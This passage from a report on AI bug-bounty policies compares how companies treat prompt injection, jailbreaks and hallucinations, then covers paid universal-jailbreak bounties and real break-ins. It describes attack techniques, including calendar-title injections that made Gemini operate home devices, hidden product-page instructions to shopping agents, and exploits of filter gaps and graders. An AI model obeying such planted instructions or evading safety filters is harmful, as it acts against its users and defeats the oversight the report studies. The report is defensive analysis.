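A company that already runs a bounty can apply the older definition without writing new rules. It wants to know about any leak of customer data, whether the attacker slipped commands into a database or instructions into an email. The definition also limits what the company is responsible for. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) supports it by noting that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop improving the grammar of an abusive letter. The comparison is weak because a model may supply the dangerous part itself, while a spell-checker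 adds almost nothing to the abuse.

The newer definition covers what is new about these products, but it would require a company to treat every false sentence they produce as a flaw, and no company could pay a bounty for each one.

Google has used a category somewhere between the two. The March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. For example, a technique for getting large numbers of fake reviews past Google Maps' defences would qualify, but a report that one business has suspicious ratings would not. Google usually wants to keep the feature and stop people exploiting it at scale. The category fits AI models fairly well, since a model that can explain chemistry can also explain dangerous chemistry. It also suggests paying for a technique that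 produces many bad answers rather than for each bad answer.

### What 264 companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods provide the broadest evidence on which definition companies use. They started with lists of AI products from the market research firm Gartner, in nine categories including model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. After merging entries from the same company, they had 264 vendors. They looked for each vendor's reporting policy on bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt files, which websites use to explain how to report security flaws, and then checked the vendor's own site.

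They found 168 policy documents and divided each into as many as 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. Forty-eight vendors mentioned AI flaws, and the researchers split the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. To test the labels, two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages. Their agreement was 0.816 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They also compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025. In the earliest, Tripadvisor removed its AI product from its bounty in December 2018.

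Piao and colleagues found that 96 vendors (36%) had no channel for reporting security flaws, not even an email address. Another 40% ran a bounty, 16% ran a disclosure programme, and the remaining 21 vendors gave only a contact address or something similar. Only 18% of all vendors mentioned AI risks, compared with 48% of model providers. Only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel. The share was 68% among data science platforms, perhaps because outsiders find those products harder to reach and attack.

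The researchers then counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw. The table shows the most relevant types, with percentages calculated from those counts.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its design) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
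| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

(In places the paper's text gives 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, which do not match its own counts.)

Companies mostly seem to apply the older definition. When a policy described a flaw by the security goal it breached, the company accepted it in 29 of 32 mentions. Companies accepted flaws much less often when they consisted only of something the model wrote.

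The percentages deserve little weight because the counts are small. If one more of the seven policies accepted hallucinations, the rate would double to 29%. The 100% for data access is based on nine mentions. Only 11 of the 264 vendors mentioned jailbreaks, and companies that keep getting unwanted reports have more reason to write an exclusion, so the counts may overstate how many companies would refuse to pay. The counts also give Skyscanner, a travel search site, the same weight as Google. The contrast between data access and hallucination is large enough to believe, but the gap between model extraction and prompt injection depends on just three exclusions.

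Piao and colleagues also sorted the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 proactive, because these companies tell testers what to do with AI reports. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain what they want. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, only add AI products or flaws to existing lists. The other eight direct AI reports to an unpaid channel outside the main programme. OpenAI was in this last group, but its new safety bounty has since made that classification out of date.

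The largest group is the 115 vendors whose policies don't address AI flaws. This omission doesn't always mean that a vendor will refuse a report. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection, even though its policy did not mention AI flaws. Forty-nine of these vendors used a bounty platform whose reporting form offered AI categories, so a tester could file a report without knowing whether it was in scope.

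The label "restrictive" is slightly misleading for the remaining 103 vendors, because only seven of them explicitly refused AI reports, and the other 96 were the companies with no reporting policy for any kind of flaw. One of the seven, the bank Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary.

The researchers found 33 bounties that published reward information for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most severe conventional flaws.

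Safe harbours were more common in policies that mentioned AI (67%) than in those that did not (18%). Policies that mentioned AI were also more likely to contain every other optional element the researchers looked for, so both differences may reflect companies with more experience of running these programmes. Mentioning AI probably doesn't cause a company to add legal protection.

### The rules at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

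OpenAI's safety bounty departs further from the older definition than Google's and Microsoft's programmes do. It covers injections that hijack a user's agent, forbidden actions that an agent performs at scale on OpenAI's own website, and, if the report shows "plausible and material harm", any other potentially harmful action by an agent. Testers may also report output that reveals proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways to evade a ban or defeat controls on automated use. A flaw that gives someone data or features beyond their permissions belongs in the security bounty instead. OpenAI may also pay, case by case, for an unlisted flaw that opens a direct path to user harm and has a discrete fix.

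Google opened a separate reward programme for AI products in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, steal a model's parameters or persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment. It also covers unauthorised use of server-side features and lasting denial of service.

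SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections are out of scope, even though they are the obvious way to change somebody's data through an assistant. Most likely, an injection earns nothing by itself but can qualify because of its consequences. Google's examples in The Hans India's *Google Offers Up to $30,000 to Hack Its AI* fit this reading. They include tricking Google Home into unlocking a door, and getting Gmail to summarise private emails and send the summary to an outsider. Google's March 2025 rules, which covered AI products before the new programme, also accepted injections that the victim could not see and that changed the victim's account.

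Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, covers the consumer versions of the Copilot assistant and follows the older definition closely. Microsoft rates an injection by what it lets an attacker do to another user. Stealing that user's data is rated critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and important if the victim has to click or take some other action. An injection with no security impact on anyone but the attacker normally earns nothing.

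The Copilot rules also exclude types of flaw for which Microsoft "is actively investigating broad mitigations". This could matter a great deal for injections, because a company may spend years looking for a general remedy, and under this rule it could refuse to pay for new examples in the meantime.

The three companies also have different rules on extracting a system prompt, the instructions that an AI product usually gives its model and does not show the user. Microsoft does not consider extraction a vulnerability. Google's March 2025 rules accepted an extracted prompt only if it contained sensitive information. OpenAI's bounty covers proprietary information about reasoning, which might include parts of an extracted prompt.

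None of these rules guarantees payment. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated on 20 November 2026, give the company sole discretion over which reports qualify. A tester who disagrees may ask for one further review within 30 days, and the result is final. If Microsoft adds a product to the programme after a tester has reported a flaw in it, that report still earns nothing.

### Why jailbreaks are usually excluded

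OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all exclude general jailbreaks from these public programmes. Brown and Jaycox (2024) give the fullest account of Google's reasons in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. They argue that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Unlike Ines's attack, which had an obvious victim, tricking a chatbot into swearing at you harms nobody.

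This is a good reason to ignore rude language, but not dangerous instructions. If someone gets a recipe for poison in their own session, the people at risk are probably outside the service, and a severity scale based on harm to other users' accounts doesn't cover them.

The second reason is that nobody can fix jailbreaks one by one. A model may have an infinite number of them, according to Brown and Jaycox, and fully preventing them may be impossible. Jailbreaks are also hard to count. One tester might get forbidden instructions by asking for a scene in a play, and another by asking for the same scene in Portuguese. If a bounty pays only the first person to report a flaw, the people running it have to decide whether the testers found one flaw or two.

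Indirect injections also come in endless variations, but companies pay for them because engineers can limit what a hijacked agent is able to do. In Ines's case, the confirmation step stopped the agent from sending the invoice, however the attacker worded the invitation. A jailbreak does its damage as soon as the user reads the answer, so the company has to prevent the answer or block it with a filter. A report of one successful prompt helps little with this, but reports of universal jailbreaks help much more, which is partly why some companies run private programmes to find them.

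The third difficulty is verification. Brown and Jaycox explain that even closely related models respond differently, and that a flaw may disappear and reappear as Google adjusts the model. Sometimes staff can't reproduce what the tester saw, even with a clear report and a video. These problems affect injections too, but with a jailbreak someone must also judge whether the answer matters. An engineer can check an attacker's inbox for a stolen invoice, but it takes a specialist to decide whether instructions about a toxin are accurate, dangerous and hard to find elsewhere. OpenAI's safety bounty therefore excludes jailbreaks that only produce information people can easily find with a search engine.

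This last problem is probably the best reason to exclude jailbreaks from an open bounty. But it applies mainly to dangerous knowledge, and the exclusions cover much more than that.

The main objection to these exclusions is that they rule out many of the harms the public cares about. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents that involved vendors in their sample, drawn from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, and misinformation another 15%. Only 5% of vendors accepted problems of this kind as reportable flaws, so a tester who finds one will rarely find a company willing to pay for it. The comparison is rough because one figure counts incidents and the other counts companies. The database also relies on journalists and public submissions, so it probably contains too many newsworthy failures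 and too few security flaws that companies fixed quietly.

The companies reply that other channels suit these problems better. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, write that Google's in-product feedback captures details such as the user's context and the model version. Its safety teams need those details to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. Microsoft accepts content reports through the same portal as security reports, under the heading "AI derived harm". It lists categories such as hate speech, self-harm and fairness for investigation but does not give them severity ratings.

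Google's point about details is a good reason to send reports to the right place, but not to refuse payment for them. Microsoft already asks bounty testers to type a short command into the chat to get a conversation number, which they include in the report. A company could ask for the same kind of number in a paid report about bias.

A feedback button works well for a customer who wants to flag one bad answer. It works less well for the tester who compared 500 pairs of job applications, because each ranking might look reasonable by itself and the bias appears only across the whole set. A bounty can cover such bias. Skyscanner's policy invites testers to look for it and gives them an example query to start with.

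Piao and colleagues do not argue that companies should pay for content problems, but they recommend that companies at least track these reports and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm. That would be a modest improvement, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone acts on a report sent through a feedback button. Brown and Jaycox wrote that testers and academics had consistently asked Google to widen its scope, and that Google planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks. When Google opened its new programme ten months later, it kept the exclusion.

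### An attack that works 30% of the time

OpenAI's rule that an indirect injection must work at least half the time can exclude a very dangerous attack.

Suppose Ines's invitation had worked on only 30% of tries and so failed the rule. If each try is independent, the chance that ten tries all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so an attacker who tries ten times has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, with a success rate of p and n tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten invitations take almost no effort to send. If the attacker sent one to each of 1,000 people whose assistants read it, about 300 of them would lose an invoice.

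The chance of success against a single victim depends on why the attack works 30% of the time. If the model's behaviour varies at random, sending ten invitations to one person gives the attacker about a 97% chance of at least one success. If the attack instead always works on the 30% of accounts that have a certain setting and never on the others, sending ten invitations to one person is no better than sending one. Sending them to ten people chosen at random would still give about a 97% chance of reaching at least one vulnerable account.

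The best argument for a threshold is that somebody has to repeat the attack. Brown and Jaycox explain that when an attempt fails, Google's staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour happens "about once every hundred times". Staff would need to run an attack with a 1% success rate 299 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. If the attack works half the time, five runs give them a 97% chance.

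An attack with a 30% success rate has the same 97% chance of working at least once in ten runs. If the threshold dropped from 50% to 30%, an engineer would need about five more runs to see such an attack work. The time needed for checking justifies refusing the one-in-a-hundred attack, but it does not obviously justify refusing one that works 30% of the time.

Measuring a success rate takes more runs than seeing one success, and OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many runs a tester should do. Ines's thirteen successes in twenty are less conclusive than they look, because an attack that really worked half the time would do at least that well in about 13% of such tests. For attacks near the threshold, whether a tester qualifies is partly luck. An attack that worked only 40% of the time would reach ten successes in twenty, and so appear to pass, in about a quarter of tests.

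A company could instead treat reliability as one part of severity. Google's March 2025 abuse rules graded both the impact of an attack and its probability, so an unlikely attack with a high impact could still earn a payment. Probability in those rules depended on factors such as whether the attacker needed access to the victim's device, but a company could include the model's randomness as another factor.

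A tester whose attack doesn't meet OpenAI's rule could reword the invitation until it works more often, but another tester may report the same flaw first, and the company goes longer without knowing about it. If the attack exposes private data, it might also qualify for the security bounty.

### Hard cases

A user asks an agent to reorder printer ink, and it buys forty cartridges from a seller that gives no refunds. Nobody attacked the agent, and it used only the permissions the user gave it. This behavior is hard to call a flaw under the older definition, but it clearly is one under the newer definition.

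OpenAI's safety bounty could accept the report as a potentially harmful action by an agent, a category that does not require an attacker. The tester would have to show plausible and material harm, and OpenAI does not state how much money is material. Forty unwanted cartridges might be enough, but one in the wrong colour almost certainly would not. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI reserves its highest rewards for consistently reproducible problems, so the tester would do better to find a type of request that reliably causes the mistake than to report one bad order.

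Google's programme would probably not pay, because the qualifying problems SecurityWeek lists are all attacks. Microsoft's severity ratings for injection are likewise based on an attacker acting against another user. The buyer of the forty cartridges would most likely have to use a feedback channel at either company.

If the seller had hidden instructions on the product page for shopping agents to order forty, the purchase would be an indirect injection, and all three companies' rules could cover it in a product within their scope. Microsoft's severity rating would still be unclear, because the user asked the agent to shop but did not click on anything suspicious. The flaw would be rated important if that request counts as user interaction and critical if it does not, although the buyer loses the same amount of money either way.

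Hallucinations can also become security flaws. If a coding assistant repeatedly recommends the same nonexistent software package, an attacker could register its name and publish malicious code under it. Google would not pay for a report of the invented name alone, because it does not count hallucinations. OpenAI's July 2024 security rules also excluded them, unless they had an "additional directly verifiable security impact" on a service in scope. A tester might demonstrate such an impact by registering the name, publishing a harmless package and letting the assistant install it on the tester's own machine. But other people's assistants might install it too, so even a harmless package could affect people who had not agreed to take part.

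When an AI product runs on another company's model, it can be unclear which company is responsible for a flaw. In its Copilot rules, Microsoft tells testers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI. If a tester uses Copilot to find a jailbreak that comes from the model, Microsoft can direct them to OpenAI, whose public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies that build on someone else's model either forward such reports themselves or disclose which model they use and where to report its flaws. Either step would get the report to the right company, but the tester would still not be paid.

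## Paid searches for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI rejects ordinary jailbreaks in its public bounty but offers $50,000 in a private one for a jailbreak that works on every question in a set it chose. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 on similar terms. A jailbreak that works across a whole subject is far more dangerous than one that produces a single bad answer, and it is easier to define in a way that a company can check.

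### Why breadth matters

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) considered what someone without scientific training would need from a model to make a chemical or biological weapon. The answers would have to be reliable, because a novice can't tell a correct procedure from a plausible wrong one. They would also have to be detailed and cover the vast majority of the questions that came up. A universal jailbreak provides all of this by effectively turning the model into a version with no safeguards.

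Much of the argument depends on the number of steps. Sharma and colleagues sketch a weapons project as a chain of steps and give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each one. If only a detailed answer will do and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak it is close to 100%. (Their own version also allows for partial answers, and they offer it as an illustration, not an estimate.)

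A real attacker would probably do better than 0.6%, because they could ask again or look up the missing step elsewhere. They could also collect several narrow jailbreaks, one for each step. But unlike someone with a universal jailbreak, they would have to start searching again whenever a new question came up.

Engineers can also do more with a report of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. The company trains them on examples that a model writes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. When engineers learn of a new type of attack, they can generate many examples of it and retrain the filters.

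### Ten questions and a pass mark

In the first bounty for its classifiers, Anthropic gave invited testers ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and asked for one technique that would get answers to all of them. Under Anthropic's current rules, testers see the questions but may not reveal them. This secrecy probably helps stop people from sharing prompts tuned to the list.

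The company also needs a rule for what counts as an answer. Sharma and colleagues put the same questions to a model without safety training and listed the key facts in its replies. A grading model then checked how many of those facts appeared in a tester's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unrestricted model's average, for example six points if the average was twelve. This grading produces a score out of ten, and only a ten wins the full reward.

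The score is less objective than it looks, because the grader had trouble telling harmless background knowledge from information someone could act on, as Sharma and colleagues admit. In the best reports, testers had mostly exploited the grading rather than beaten the filters. Some answers, for example, gained points by being very long and would have been much less useful to a poisoner than their scores suggest.

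The choice of questions also affects whether anyone wins, because a tester has to pass all ten and a single very hard one can prevent that. Only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest.

### The first bounty

Anthropic announced the bounty in August 2024, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 800 people applied and the company invited 405 of them, including academics, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. The company estimated the testers' total hours from its logs and from their own reports, which may have overstated the time they spent. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The often-quoted "more than 3,000 hours" comes from the lower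 end of that interval.

Testers submitted 113 reports over two months. Nine reports passed on more than six of the ten questions, but none passed on all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best tester passed on six across all of that tester's reports combined. Anthropic paid $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes.

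In one report, the tester at first appeared to have gotten the model to answer everything. The researchers traced this to a mistake in how they had connected the filter to the model, which let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the filter flagged an answer. They did not count the report as a universal jailbreak because the filter itself had worked. That makes sense in a study of filters, but a live product includes both the filter and its connection to the model, and the same mistake there would have given a real attacker the same text.

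The filters in this test were also too strict to use, because they blocked about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic had chosen robustness over convenience to learn whether a defence was possible at all, so the result shows only that 183 people could not fully break a system this strict.

### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question on chemical weapons. It began without prizes, but on the third day the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

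Nobody passed Anthropic's jailbreak challenge in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, because that tester had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last question. The other two passed with several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

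The public and the invited experts attacked different systems, so the results do not show that the public succeeded where the experts had failed. Anthropic later linked the winning jailbreak to a version of the classifiers that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, so the public almost certainly faced much more lenient filters. The public challenge also had fewer questions on a narrower subject, and an automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer had passed. In the first bounty, testers could usually submit a report, learn which answers passed and try once more.

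The grader mistakenly declined to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that running the grader again would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions, and it regraded the work of two people who had stopped one level short. The total of 339 participants apparently leaves out anyone who tried the first question and never passed it, since Anthropic's chart shows the same number of people passing that question.

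### Later rounds

Anthropic kept rebuilding the filters and paying people to attack them. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved the testers to Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on four versions of the system. Testers had eight questions and the same pass mark of half the detail. The table compares these rounds with the two earlier tests.

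| Filters tested | Model protected | Ordinary traffic refused | Size of the search | Universal jailbreaks found by bounty testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 44% | About 4,700 hours | 0 |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.38 points more than without filters | About 3,700 hours | 1 |
| Separate filters for input and output | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.073% | 695,000 attempts | 4 |
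| One filter that reads the question and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% | 226,000 attempts | 1 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious chats to a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% | 569,000 attempts | 0 |
| A cheap check of the model's internal activity, backed by a stronger filter | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% | 198,000 attempts, about 1,700 hours | 0 |

The four testers who beat the separate filters needed 27 hours on average, by their own estimates. The one who beat the combined filter needed 100 hours. Anthropic's public summary of the paper mentions only the universal jailbreak from the 2025 challenge, not these five.

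Cunningham and colleagues also count "high-risk" flaws, defined as attacks that pass on more than five of the eight questions. Counting these flaws is more useful than counting universal jailbreaks alone, because near misses are more common and someone who has six answers may be close to getting all eight. Testers found 13 such flaws in the separate filters and one in the newest system.

An attack that gets past a filter can also make the model less competent. The researchers tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one and to 32% under the other. A test that requires detailed answers to every question is therefore harder to pass than one that only requires the model to stop refusing. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers, because someone could probably design another that reduces accuracy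 less.

### The programmes now running

Anthropic runs a standing programme in which invited testers attack a copy of its deployed model. The programme covers biological threats and takes reports at any time. The reward depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and Anthropic alone decides the grading. The company also uses the programme to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks. In the May 2025 update, it began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on social media or public forums.

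In July 2026 the company added a separate HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks.

OpenAI ran a series of short biology bounties before launching a permanent one. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened applications in July 2025 for a ten-level challenge on ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) followed that autumn, with $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer ten biological and chemical questions and $10,000 for the first team to get answers to all ten with several prompts. The GPT-5.5 round had five questions and ran from 28 April to 27 July 2026, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The permanent programme's $50,000 reward is twice what OpenAI offered before, but less than a third of the $172,000 maximum that Pogorelec reports for the company's security bounty.

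The number of questions greatly affects how hard the reward is to win. A prompt that works on each question 80% of the time, independently, would clear five questions in a single run about 33% of the time, but ten only about 11% of the time. OpenAI's rounds are therefore hard to compare with one another, and even harder to compare with Anthropic's.

OpenAI has published much less about what its testers found. Its July 2026 announcement of the permanent programme, made a year after the first round, gives no results from any round, and its testers have signed non-disclosure agreements. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone won the earlier rewards. The company may have doubled the reward because nobody had, or because somebody had and it wanted to attract more people like them.

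### What an unclaimed reward shows

A filter that blocked every message would never be jailbroken, so a bounty with no winner is good evidence for a filter only if the product still answers ordinary questions. The refusal rates in the table therefore matter as much as the number of jailbreaks. Testers found no universal jailbreak for either the 2024 prototype or the newest of Anthropic's filters in the table, but the newest had a far lower refusal rate.

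Bounty testers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the separate filters. If the newest filters were no better, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.14 on average, with about a 32% chance of finding none. The high-risk flaws are somewhat stronger evidence that the newest filters are better. At the old rate, testers would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none only about 12% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, because testers learn from their failures and one person may send thousands of similar prompts. The newer filters are probably better, but the counts alone don't establish it.

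When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in over 1,000 hours. If testers could find one every 330 hours on average, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. A search of this length therefore can't confidently rule out a jailbreak that would take one person about eight weeks of full-time work to find.

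A system can have a universal jailbreak even when no one claims the reward, and the strongest evidence for this comes from testers outside the bounties. Bounty testers made 569,000 attempts on the system with the lightweight and stronger filters and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief first round of testing. A bounty measures only what its participants could do in the time they gave it, and a state or a well-funded criminal group may have more skilled people and more time.

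Bounty testers have some advantages over real attackers. A grader tells them whether the answer is good, while somebody trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. In the public challenge, Anthropic left its filters unchanged all week so that participants could keep working on the same target. On its ordinary service, it can investigate users who repeatedly set off the filters and update the filters when it learns of a flaw. But testers had little reason to improve a jailbreak after it reached the half-detail mark, because they had already earned the money. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people with more incentive might have found more powerful attacks.

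Anthropic says that, besides offering the bounty, it runs more powerful filters on past conversations to look for jailbreak attempts it missed, and pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets. These measures help it learn whether somebody has found a universal jailbreak and prefers to use or sell it rather than report it, which it can't learn from the bounty.

Anthropic thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak in Fable 5 is probably impossible, and it wants the remaining ones to be slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. For that aim, how long a successful tester took is more informative than whether anyone succeeded, and the companies should publish this time for every round.

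### When a narrow jailbreak is enough

Counting only universal jailbreaks as successes can also hide failures that matter to other people. SC Media, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, reports that a public bounty of about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreaks but two that worked on specific, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none. Soon after the launch on 9 June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model with a prompt. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

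Then researchers at Amazon bypassed the filters and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because every other model it tested, including weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. The company also trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests.

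Anthropic may well have been right about the danger. But its long bounty had turned up no universal jailbreak, and a narrow jailbreak still led to its best public model being taken off the market for more than two weeks. The company and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious the finding was.

In response, Anthropic drafted a 0-to-4 severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. Breadth is now one of four factors, along with how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. The company can raise the grade but not lower it, so a narrow jailbreak that exposes a critical flaw in widely used software could still score high. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, however broad it is. Based on Anthropic's account of what the Amazon technique produced, it would probably have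 scored 0 or close to it.

Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for the later Fable 5.1. If it was using this scale, that is a weaker assurance than saying nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because a broad technique could rate below critical if it was hard to find or took great skill to use.

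## What testers have found in live AI products

The best-known break-ins to live AI products used methods other than universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model and its filters. The model was only part of the problem in two of the three cases below, and it was not at fault in the third.

A model fault is a failure in how the model treats its input, such as obeying an instruction that a stranger put in an email. A product fault is a failure in the software around the model, including logins, permissions, filters, connections to other services and the page that displays the answers. Engineers can usually fix a product fault such as a wrong setting and check that it stays fixed. With a model fault, they often have to limit what a fooled model can do, as they did with Ines's assistant.

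All three cases are public because the people who found the flaws wanted to write about them, and the cases are probably more dramatic than the average bug report.

### From an image upload to OpenAI's source code

On 25 July 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm, got into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and, through them, into OpenAI's private code. They waited until 13 September to publish the details in *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026). CBS News reported the break-in five days later in *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026).

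The researchers started with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on another company's software, Discourse, and lets people log in with their OpenAI accounts. They suspected that control of the forum might give them further access to OpenAI, so on 23 July they began studying how Discourse handles uploaded images. Discourse relied on a library called libheif for one family of image formats. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of the Discourse software and asked it to look for security problems in libheif. Claude found that the installed version lacked some security fixes, which left a memory error that an attacker could trigger with a specially made image.

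Early on 25 July, the researchers used the error to run their own code on the forum's server and take administrator control. OpenAI had also misconfigured its single sign-on, the system that lets one account open several services. This second flaw let the researchers get from the forum into the ChatGPT accounts of people who logged in there, including OpenAI staff. At least one employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's main code repository. The researchers had that employee's Codex propose a harmless change to the code, so that they could prove their access without reading anything confidential. The whole effort took less than 72 hours.

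The researchers say a criminal could have gone much further, taking over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of anyone who logged in to the forum, along with any GitHub, Slack or email accounts that person had connected. They did not try all of this, so the full extent is a reasonable inference.

Every fault in this chain was a product fault. Nobody had tricked a language model, although CBS News wrote that the break-in added to concerns about "the vulnerability of leading large language models to cyberattacks". The attackers used Claude as a tool, and Codex followed instructions sent from an employee's account. The image flaw would have been just as dangerous on a forum unrelated to AI, and Hacktron has since traced the same library to Slack, Meta and several common tools for building websites. The AI product made a stolen login more serious, because one ChatGPT account could give access to everything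 its owner had connected to it.

The researchers got in through a forum that OpenAI says it had explicitly excluded from its bounty. The July 2024 version of OpenAI's rules gave safe harbour only to research that followed them. Among other things, researchers had to test only systems in scope and use only their own accounts. Unless OpenAI had relaxed those rules by 2026, the researchers were probably unprotected when they entered the forum and the employees' accounts. They reported the image flaw through Discourse's own programme on HackerOne, but permission to test forum software does not obviously extend to a customer's running forum.

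The researchers sent OpenAI their first report through Bugcrowd between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC. They went into the employees' accounts that afternoon, added the evidence to the report and stopped at about 15:30. OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:49, roughly 14 hours after the first report. Discourse had its own fix ready two days later. It also began processing images in a sandbox to limit the damage from similar flaws.

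On 1 September OpenAI paid $6,500 and said the payment was for the flaw on its own side, not for the actions against Discourse. Under the July 2024 rules, $6,500 was the top of the ordinary range and $20,000 was the overall maximum. The researchers had spent less than $3,000 on AI use, according to *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026).

Hacktron sells security testing, and its website advertises a partnership with OpenAI in a banner above Pedhapati's *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face*. The firm therefore had good reason to make the story sound impressive, but OpenAI's payment and Discourse's public advisory support the main facts.

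### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

A real attack closely resembles Ines's invented one on a mail assistant. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant operate devices in the victim's home. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation.

Gemini divided its work among several agents, including one that read the calendar and one that controlled home devices. A central model, called the orchestrator, planned the work and decided which agent to use. Google had tried to limit the danger in this design by allowing only the orchestrator to start another agent and by keeping each agent's working material separate. But the orchestrator still had to see each agent's output, and the calendar agent's output included the titles of the user's events.

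The researchers put their instructions in the title of a calendar event. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the calendar agent passed the title to the orchestrator, which treated it as a request from the user. The instructions could stay inactive until the user made an ordinary reply, such as thanking the assistant. Gemini then opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights.

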